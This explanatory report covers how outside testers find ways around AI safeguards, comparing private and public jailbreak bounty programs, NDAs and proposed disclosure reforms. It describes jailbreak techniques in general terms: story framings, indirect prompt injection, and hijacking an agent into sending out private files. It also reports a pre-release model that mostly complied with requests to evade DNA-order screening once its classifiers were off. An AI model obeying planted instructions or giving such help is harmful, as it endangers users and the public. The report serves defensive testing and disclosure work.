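# The shortage of people who can test AI safeguards, and whether private programs can recruit enough of them

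## What safeguard testing is and who may take part

Safeguard testing is the search for ways around the measures that keep an AI system from producing output or taking actions that its developer forbids. Developers do some of this work with their own staff and also use outsiders, including security researchers and specialists in chemical and biological risk. Some developers pay outsiders for what they find. Each developer must decide whom to admit. A program open to anyone may attract many beginners, while an invitation-only program may miss skilled people the developer didn't think to invite. This choice matters more if skilled testers are scarce, as people debating the issue assume.

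### Safeguards and ways around them

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue a passage. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code or operate other software. A model can learn things its developer does not want it to share, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A safeguard is a measure that stops the system from producing such output or taking harmful actions.

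Some safeguards are built into the model itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a definition quoted in Parsons's *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (2026), gives the examples of refusal training, which adjusts the model so that it declines certain requests, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge the model already has. The NCSC also gives an example of a safeguard outside the model, the auxiliary classifier, which is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks what looks forbidden. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* adds that a developer can place hidden instructions ahead of every conversation, remove harmful material from the training data (which works only before training), or watch for misuse and limit the accounts of people who attempt it.

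A safeguard bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is any input or method that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Britain's Government Digital Service, which was trying out a chatbot for the government's website, described jailbreaking in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) as deliberately manipulating a language model into producing inappropriate or harmful content, and warned that no model is immune. The manipulation can be simple. For example, a user whose plain question is refused might ask for a short story in which a chemist explains the same thing to her apprentice. The NCSC's list of bypasses also includes attacks on a system that somebody else is using. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the system follows them when it reads the text on the user's behalf. In agent hijacking, an attacker takes over an agent, which is a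 system that can act as well as answer, and makes it send out the user's private files, for instance.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays outside testers under the rules of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The rules distinguish narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the particulars of one question, from universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts. Developers worry about the universal kind. One forbidden answer usually does little harm, but a person who wants to build a weapon has dozens of questions, many of which come up only after an earlier step has gone wrong. With narrow jailbreaks, he would need a new trick for each question. A universal jailbreak works throughout the conversation, and he can pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

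Developers judge whether a jailbreak is universal by counting the questions it gets the model to answer. In its 2024 bounty, Anthropic treated a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to a set number of questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required testers to find a single prompt that got answers to all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical safety.

Outsiders have trouble telling how hard it is to find a jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works on such attacks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media but can look very hard in the papers that companies publish. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives firmer evidence. According to Computer Weekly, the institute found some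 bypass for every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Both impressions can be right, because a mildly improper answer is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak of a well-defended system.

### Why a bypass is not an ordinary bug

The idea of asking strangers to report such weaknesses comes from software security. In an analysis from about 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described how researchers and software makers had spent some forty years developing policies and informal norms for reporting flaws and getting them fixed. Much of that carries over to AI, but three software security practices carry over badly, and they affect who can do the work.

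An ordinary bug tends to recur whenever someone repeats the steps that caused it, but language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. A report therefore needs a success rate as well as a demonstration. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a report that planted text can hijack a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Such a threshold excludes flukes, but a bypass that falls below it can still be dangerous. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That would be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying, provided that nobody is monitoring the account.

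Weaknesses in a language model are also difficult to repair. In a conventional program, the instructions and the user's input are distinct. Clark's *Combatting malicious AI prompting* gives the example of a login form, where the programmer's code can inspect what the user typed and reject or clean it. A language model receives both instructions and input as text. Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports the NCSC's warning in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in that way, because no such separation exists inside the model.

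CSET had already argued that patches for flaws in machine learning often fix only part of the problem, and that they can be expensive or reduce performance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, are more hopeful and write that a company can usually implement a fix once it knows of a jailbreak. These positions are compatible, because a developer can retrain a classifier to catch one known trick without blocking the whole family of related tricks. A tester's report is therefore much more useful if it describes the family, explaining why a prompt works and which variants also get through, than if it contains only a single working prompt.

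The third difficulty is judging severity. According to techUK (2025), when someone reports a vulnerability in conventional software, it is validated and ranked by the damage it could cause, and security teams use the ranking to decide what to repair first. The trade body argues that businesses are wrong to expect the same process to work for AI. One reason is that the damage depends on where the model is used. The same bypass might be embarrassing in a homework helper but disastrous in an agent with access to a company's payments. It is also unclear how to rank an answer that is forbidden but useless. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find through a search engine, and few would object. The disputes are over more serious answers, which would help an expert a little or a novice a lot, and a tester may need real knowledge of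 biology or cyber attacks to argue how severe they are.

A qualified tester is someone who can find a serious bypass in a current system, show that it matters, and report it so that others can reproduce it. This definition is stricter than "someone who can jailbreak a chatbot", and estimates of the number of testers will depend heavily on which definition the estimator uses.

Many companies do not yet provide for safeguard testers. Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The exclusions vendors listed most often were jailbreaking and hallucination (the confident invention of falsehoods). The researchers classed 46 vendors as actively clarifying their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.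 Because the sample extends far beyond the few companies at the frontier, it is weak evidence of how those companies behave. But it suggests that vendors of ordinary AI products will often be unwilling to hear from a tester who finds a bypass.

### Bounties, disclosure and the levels of access

Organisations that want to hear from outside researchers can run two basic kinds of program. A bounty program pays researchers for valid findings, while a disclosure program gives them a way to report findings without promising payment. The UK's Department for Business and Trade runs a disclosure program for its own computer systems. It takes reports through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programs, and tells researchers in advance that they will get no reward. The UK agencies have proposed calling the AI equivalents Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes,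 according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

Payment is one choice and access is another. Intigriti, a company that, like HackerOne, connects organisations with independent security researchers, offers its customers four levels of access, which Intigriti's *Program confidentiality levels* sets out from the closed end to the open one:

- An invitation-only program is visible only to researchers whom the organiser has picked. Organisers typically begin with 15 to 20 people and add others over time.
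- An application program shows its existence to everyone but hides the details of its scope. Researchers apply, and the organiser decides whom to accept.
- A registered program is open to every researcher with an account on the platform. The organiser may restrict it to those whose identity the platform has checked.
- A public program also appears on the open website, though a researcher still has to register before submitting anything.

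Registered and public programs differ in little more than advertising. The important distinction is between these two levels, where anyone who signs up may send in a report, and the other two, where the organiser chooses the testers.

Companies use the word "private" inconsistently, which can make their announcements confusing to compare. Parsons, Intigriti's chief operating officer, reserves it for invitation-only programs. OpenAI (2026) describes its bounty for biological risks as an "ongoing private program" but takes applications on a rolling basis. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic called a program "invite-only" although researchers could apply for an invitation through a form. It said it limited numbers so that it could give timely feedback. Here, a private program is limited to researchers whom the organiser has invited or has accepted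 after an application, while a public program is open to anyone who registers.

Every level of access also requires staff time. Someone has to triage the incoming reports, which means sorting them, discarding duplicates, rerunning each alleged bypass and judging how serious it is. Triage is slow for safeguards because a reviewer may have to run a prompt many times and then ask a specialist whether the answer was dangerous. Intigriti advises customers to start with a restrictive level of access and widen it as they become more confident that they can handle the reports.

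### How the question arose

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI raised the question of openness in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI's list of publications dates to 2 September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounty programs for bypasses. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote the post. Rowe reports that they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software disclosure and drew on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and helping to judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

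The agencies broadly welcomed the new programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they hoped that outside reports would keep safeguards fit for purpose after a system's release, encourage responsible disclosure, and give researchers a place to practise their skills. They said that before inviting outsiders, a developer should have sound basic security, review its own safeguards, and deal with the weaknesses it finds. It should also define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. The agencies also cautioned that triage could be expensive and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer.

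The agencies ended the post with questions for further research and did not recommend a design. They asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, what a developer should do about the weaknesses testers find, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models. They also asked how public and open the programs should be and which incentives suit testers. On openness, they raised the possibility of a hybrid in which anyone may take part and trusted testers get extra access.

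Parsons addressed those last two questions on 24 March 2026. He wrote that one could argue private programs are more likely to attract enough skilled researchers, because expertise in AI security is relatively scarce. But he added that "public programs are how many researchers learn and improve, increasing supply". He called the choice strategic and said an organisation might have to try one kind of program and learn from the result. He also suggested that an organiser could combine the two by using a public program with a narrow scope to find capable people, then inviting them to private programs on other systems.

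Parsons offered this as an argument to consider, without figures for either half, and acknowledged that nobody has yet benchmarked supply and demand for these skills. Intigriti sells both private and public programs, so it has no obvious commercial reason to prefer one, though it does gain if customers conclude that they need outside researchers. Still, his remark about learning points to a problem for developers. Recruiting only proven testers brings in useful reports at once but leaves the training of beginners to somebody else. If a developer admits beginners, it has to pay to sort their weak reports, and the ones who improve are then free to work for its competitors.

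The choice between private and public programs therefore depends on how scarce qualified testers are and whether private programs already recruit enough of them. It also depends on whether public programs produce new qualified testers or mostly attract people who already had the skill, and on how much of the work automated testing can do.

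## The case for private programs

The main argument for private programs begins with the shortage of skilled people. Parsons put it in a single sentence, but it needs several steps:

1. Few people are qualified testers.
2. An organiser can identify them by their track record, such as bypasses they have already found.
3. These people will give more time to a program that invites them directly, pays them well and stays in close contact with them than they would give to an open call.
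4. A private program therefore gets more skilled work than an open call.

Skilled people can also answer an open call, so the shortage alone does not favour private programs. If the same thirty experts would enter either kind of program and work equally hard in both, the private one would get no more skilled work. Its defenders have to show that those experts work more hours when invited. They can reasonably argue that an expert with a job and other offers has little reason to enter a crowded contest where her report may go unread for weeks.

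The companies that run private programs have not made this whole argument themselves. Anthropic says it limits the number of participants so that it can give timely feedback, and OpenAI gives no reason in the announcements of its biology bounties. But the programs' terms show whom the companies look for and what they offer.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI invited applications to test ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The company planned to invite people from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" (red-teamers attack a system to test it). It also considered applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone OpenAI accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering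 all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

The first tester to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat, would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed within weeks, and testing began on 16 September. The rewards, vetting and NDA stayed the same, but the task became harder. The prompt now had to work "without prompting moderation", which seems to mean without triggering the systems that detect forbidden content.

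OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. It covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, an application for OpenAI's coding agent, and cut the ten questions to five, all on biology. It kept the top reward at $25,000 but dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts. Applicants who missed the first cohort could still join a later one.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned this bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward applied to GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, although testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Applicants to the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply. The NDA remains, and OpenAI's public notice still carried these terms on 29 October 2026. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about changes in scope, so outsiders can't be sure which model those researchers are currently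 testing.

Experts may value the change to an ongoing program as much as the extra money. A specialist who was busy in September 2025 could easily have missed the GPT-5 round, but the current program lets her choose when to work.

OpenAI has no public program that pays for this kind of finding. When it launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks and told interested researchers to apply to its private campaigns.

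### Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty

Anthropic began with an invite-only program on HackerOne that paid people for finding safety problems in models it had already released. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a new round to test safeguards that the company had not yet released. The round offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company said the round would begin invite-only and that it planned to widen participation later.

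The invited testers attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which are auxiliary classifiers that follow written principles about what Claude may and may not discuss. Anthropic gave the testers ten forbidden questions and let them use any technique. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got Claude to answer all ten questions in detail.

In May 2025, Anthropic ran another round to test an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The top reward rose to $25,000, and the scope narrowed to CBRN weapons. The company started with researchers from the 2024 round, then took applications from experienced red-teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. The round ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the round's participants would move to a new private program on Claude Opus 4.

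These rounds let Anthropic look for weaknesses before it had to rely on the safeguards. The classifiers were part of the protections that its safety policy would require for more capable models. If someone had found a universal jailbreak in the spring of 2025, Anthropic would have paid a reward and done some retraining, but a jailbreak found after release could have left a dangerous model open to misuse.

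Under terms dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic's program runs continuously and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It now covers only biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions and pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Testers get free access to a version of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Anthropic also occasionally runs smaller programs for them on classifiers it hopes to launch.

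Testers may say that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who think such NDAs are too broad, were still quoting this rule in August 2026. In 2024, Anthropic planned to widen participation, but it has not done so for this program, which still requires an application.

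### Gray Swan's private arenas

A developer can also hire a company that already has a group of testers. Gray Swan, based in Pittsburgh, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. It is best known for its public Arena, an online platform where people compete for prize money by getting models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company also runs private arenas for the leading developers. Participants in these are vetted and sign NDAs. They sometimes work on models without safeguards, whereas the public Arena uses only models with them.

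The public contests also help Gray Swan recruit. When the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026, it offered top performers a way into its red-teaming community, whose members work on testing contracts. Contest results are a better basis for choosing testers than an application form, because Gray Swan has seen the contestants attack current models under the same rules.

### Testing the argument from scarcity

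Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the most advanced models had shrunk as companies moved from chatbots to agents. Fooling a chatbot mostly took clever wording, but attacking an agent can take more technical knowledge, because a tester may have to configure a test environment and plant instructions on a web page that the agent will visit.

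Fredrikson knows the field well, but his company sells access to testers and benefits if developers think testers are hard to find. He also said that an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. If he is right about both, the shortage is real but training could reduce it fairly quickly.

The premise about track record has a more obvious weakness, because skilled testers may have no track record until an open contest lets them build one. The top performer on the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. Before the contest, he would probably have had little experience to list on a form that asked about AI red-teaming, security or biology. The record he built there would have made any organiser want him.

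One case can't show how many such people there are, and a defender of private programs can reply that organisers only need a group much better than the average entrant. Selecting by past success will usually produce one. But the people they miss also matter, especially when skill is scarce.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a thousand people would enter an open program and twenty of them are qualified. The organiser of a private program selects by track record and accepts fourteen of the twenty, along with 49 of the other 980. Qualified people then make up 22% of the private program's testers, compared with 2% of the open program's. Suppose also that each qualified tester has an independent 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and that the others have no chance. The chance that somebody finds one is then 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) in the open program and 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴) in the private one.

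To catch up, the private program would have to raise each of its fourteen qualified testers' chance of finding a jailbreak from 5% to about 7%. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate per hour, each would need to work about 43% longer, though better access or advice could replace some of the extra hours. A private program can therefore do better than the open one in this comparison, but the organiser must both choose testers well and get more out of them than an open program would.

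Organisers could miss fewer people by testing applicants who have no record. OpenAI's 150-word plan was a small step in this direction, since it let a newcomer with a good idea describe it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further by proposing a practice environment with nothing sensitive in it, where applicants would try out their methods and explain how they changed their strategy. A language model could grade the attempts to save staff time. The program would stay private and past success would matter less, but the organiser would have to build the environment and check that performance in it predicts performance on the real system.

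The remaining premise is that private programs win more of an expert's time, and pay is part of the case for it. OpenAI's private reward is $50,000, while its public Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500 for flaws in the company's agentic products, as Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The forum post, written while the GPT-5.5 bounty was open, gives an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. But the two programs pay for different findings, and a universal biology jailbreak may simply be harder to find and worth more to OpenAI than most of the reports its public program receives.

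Public programs can pay well too, since the developer sets the prize. Anthropic opened a challenge to anyone in February 2025 and paid the winners a total of $55,000, according to The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025). One winner found a universal jailbreak, which nobody in the earlier invited round had done, although that round tested a different version of the safeguards.

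Private bounties also compete with other work. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its bug bounty reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November. That is more than three times the top biology reward. Few people will be able to do both, but those who can may prefer to look for security flaws even if the biology program personally invites them.

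How a bounty divides its prize money affects how much time experts will give it. OpenAI offered its 2025 prizes only to the first person or team to succeed. If twenty equally able testers compete for a single $25,000 prize, each can expect to earn at most $1,250, before any smaller awards, and less if the prize might go unclaimed. An organiser can make the work more attractive to strong testers by limiting how many of them compete. Keeping out beginners raises the experts' expected earnings much less, because beginners would seldom have won. Anthropic reduces the problem by paying for every new universal jailbreak, so a second tester with a different method can also earn a reward.

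Closer contact between organisers and testers is a more convincing advantage. A tester who learns quickly why a report failed can start sooner on a better attack. Anthropic promised testers in its early rounds detailed instructions and feedback, and it brought the 2024 group into the 2025 round, so people who already knew how the classifiers behaved could build on their earlier work. An organiser could not easily give the same attention to a thousand strangers. But private programs lose some experts because of their NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one interested person who thought that signing one was "a lot to ask".

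The scarcity argument for private programs is plausible but weaker than it first appears. Choosing testers by track record helps an organiser avoid weak applicants but does little to find new talent, and a developer can offer high pay in either kind of program. The argument is strongest where the organiser works closely with the same people over several rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic could test this by publishing how many hours their invited testers work and how many serious bypasses they find per hour.

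### Reasons that do not depend on scarcity

Even if skilled testers were plentiful, a developer might want to keep some of the work private. In a biology bounty, a successful report contains the information that the safeguard was meant to withhold. The questions can also be sensitive, because a good list shows which problems experts think a weapon-maker would need to solve. Private programs limit how many people see this material and bind them by contract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, despite their objections, agree that NDAs address a serious risk, since a criminal could use a jailbreak a tester published before the developer fixed it.

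Anthropic has built this concern into its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for the last of these, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, so confidentiality alone can lower a technique's severity rating.

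A company can, however, keep findings secret without restricting who may test. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it opened its bounties on them, so anyone with an account could look for a jailbreak. People whose applications OpenAI rejected could keep looking, but with no prospect of a reward and no obligation to keep quiet. For a released model, then, the need to contain findings is a better reason to protect the questions and reports than to limit who may submit a report.

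Anthropic handles other jailbreaks more openly. It accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model from anyone, without an NDA, though it does not pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government over that model's cyber abilities, and they doubt that biology is any harder to handle openly. They may underestimate the difference between the two fields, because a company can fix a software flaw after it is published, but nobody can easily undo the release of a recipe for a pathogen. Even in biology, though, Anthropic once put a specific weapons question on a public form for reporting jailbreaks, according to the forum post, so it evidently thought at least one question was safe to make public.

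The case for private programs is much stronger when testers need a model that the developer could not safely give to the public. Some tests require a version without safeguards. Testers can compare it with the guarded version to see how much dangerous help the safeguards block. They can also switch off one layer of protection at a time to find out whether the others work without it. If anyone could register for such access, an attacker could get dangerous help from the unguarded model without having to find a jailbreak.

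SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a good example. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, received several versions of OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. One version had its biological classifiers switched off, and another had no biological safeguards at all. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The versions with full safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

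SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Someone testing the ordinary product would have seen only refusals. The weakness would have appeared only after someone got past the classifiers, when the model's own training would have offered little protection against these requests. SecureBio did this work as an established evaluator outside any bounty, so the case provides little evidence of how well invited freelancers perform. But it shows that a trusted tester can find a weakness that even a very skilled member of the public would probably miss.

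Private programs also cost less to run. In the made-up example, if every participant sent in one report and each report took an hour to check, the open program would need a thousand hours of staff time and the private one 63. Most of the saving comes from turning away people who were unlikely to find anything, so it does not depend on a shortage of testers.

How much a developer saves depends on the task. OpenAI's biology bounties are for one prompt that works from a clean chat on a fixed list of questions. A reviewer can rerun such a prompt in minutes and discard it if the model refuses, so even a large number of bad reports might be manageable. Reports that pass this check take longer because a specialist has to grade the answers. The forum post suggests using a language model for this grading so that developers could accept reports from the public. That could remove many hopeless submissions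 with little effort, but a developer would still want a specialist to check an apparent success before paying $50,000 for it.

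## The case for open and two-tier programs

A private program draws only on the people its organiser has found and accepted. The argument for opening a program is about the people this leaves out, including skilled applicants the organiser rejected and people who never heard of the program.

One reason to want open and two-tier programs is that their entrants may try different things. The UK agencies, in a passage that Parsons quotes, wrote that more open programs "encourage diversity of submissions". In the earlier made-up example, a private program has fourteen qualified testers, each with an independent 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, so the chance that at least one finds one is 51%. Assuming independence is generous, because people from the same small circle read the same papers and try the same tricks. If the fourteen were really seven pairs whose members always succeeded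 or failed together, the chance would fall to 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). Entrants in an open program also copy one another, but they probably come from more places.

*AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 proposal by Rethink Priorities, takes its evidence for variety from software security. The Chrome browser's bounty had made 31 awards for bugs that its organisers considered clever or novel, and one outsider's exploit led to a review that uncovered several more vulnerabilities. The researchers who collected these examples called them anecdotal. Rethink Priorities also argued that a bounty could be worth running even if it found little that a developer's own staff had missed, because it would identify good testers who could later join red teams or auditing firms.

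Newcomers also need somewhere to practise. Anyone can try to jailbreak a released chatbot, but asking it for forbidden material usually breaks the developer's usage policy. A public program gives beginners permission and a defined target, and if the organiser replies properly, they get some idea of why an attempt failed.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued for better ways to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release. Both have first-hand knowledge of the work and a stake in how companies treat the people who do it.

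Critics of existing programs complain that researchers often have nowhere to report a jailbreak, that the programs' NDAs are too broad, and that developers grade the findings themselves. Only some of these complaints concern the supply of testers; the rest are about accountability, meaning whether anyone outside a company can tell how well its safeguards work.

Channels for reporting jailbreaks are missing mainly because developers don't offer them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, and that for weapons-related answers the route is a private bounty. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, though SpaceXAI tells researchers to email its safety address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak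 and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Somebody at the company may have read Barton-Cooper's email and fixed the problem without telling him, but a tester who gets no reply has little reason to write again. Barton-Cooper already had the skill and had done the work for free, so the company could have gained a qualified tester just by answering him.

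People outside the private bounties have had at least one place to report jailbreaks, since Anthropic has at some point had a public form, but a form helps only those who know about it. People often report through personal contacts at the companies instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but an unknown researcher doesn't have any.

Piao and colleagues searched the web, the main bounty platforms and the standard file where websites list a security contact, and found that more than a third of AI vendors had no disclosure channel. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one, and about half mentioned AI risks. But vendors that mention AI may still refuse reports of jailbreaks, and only three of the eleven that took a position on jailbreaks accepted them.

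The researchers relied on public documents, so they could not count private programs. Some vendors also accept reports of AI flaws without saying so publicly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders struggle to find out where to report flaws than that vendors would ignore their reports.

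Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised researchers some protection from legal action (a safe harbour), compared with 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these promises clearly cover jailbreakers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. Thirty-four experts, including one at Bugcrowd, which hosts bounty programs, have called for standard protections for outside researchers who test AI.

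NDAs affect both supply and accountability. In software security, researchers traditionally kept a finding from the public for a few months while the company fixed it, then published. In the meantime, they could privately tell other affected parties. Anthropic has a similar bug bounty policy on HackerOne, which supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, although they must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation. Testers in its biology bounty can't publish even the jailbreaks that the company has fixed, because the NDA covers them.

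Some capable people will refuse those terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially if it might not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to mostly critical comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. These comments are weak evidence, since nobody knows how many of the critics could have found a jailbreak or would have applied on better terms.

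The NDAs may do more harm to the supply of testers by hiding what testers have achieved. Private programs choose people by track record, yet someone who finds a serious jailbreak in Anthropic's biology program is allowed to tell the next organiser only that she took part. The NDAs also keep beginners from studying how she did it.

The complaint about accountability is that governments and other developers don't learn about the findings either. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the NDAs don't clearly allow the tester to warn the other companies. The public also can't find out how often a company's safeguards fail or how quickly it repairs them.

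Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models almost entirely on grounds of accountability. A company that likes to say its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Even FAR.AI, with its contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Testers are tempted to overstate severity, since a severe finding improves their pay and reputation, so an independent grader would be useful to both sides. Grading also affects the supply of testers, though less, because a tester who can't see the rules can't judge whether a month's work is likely to pay.

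### Narrower NDAs and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- NDAs should still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but testers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They should also be free to notify governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish grading rules detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to tell whether a finding qualifies. Where a developer grades its own reports, testers should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert.
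- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should routinely share jailbreaks and defences with one another. Several already have an agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive reports and grade them by a common standard. It would notify every affected developer at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

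Under this proposal, anyone could submit a report, but the clearing house would check their identity and bind them with the narrower kind of NDA, so they could not publish a working weapons jailbreak at will. Defenders of private programs who mainly fear leaks could accept much of this.

Software for part of the job already exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a free tool that puts a report into a standard format and can send it to many recipients. They consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems, where one form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. Someone whose finding affected several companies often had to fill in a separate form for each.

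Reporters using FLARE-AI first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing evidence of such material may be a crime, the tool directs those reporters to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and the reporter chooses who receives the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the version released in July 2026 can send submissions to the CERT Coordination Center.

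Security researchers tried early versions of the tool on real flaws they had found, and its developers clarified confusing terms and added missing options in response. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It could save a skilled tester hours of paperwork, but a company that ignores safety reports could still ignore well-formatted ones.

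### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has already made one kind of jailbreak reporting much more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). When it restored access in July, it opened the HackerOne program that takes cyber jailbreaks from anyone. Researchers are not paid and do not have to sign an NDA. They may publish after agreeing the timing with the company and may send the same jailbreak to other developers.

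Anthropic also published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It combines a jailbreak's four scores into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, Anthropic rates it CJS-0 without further scoring.

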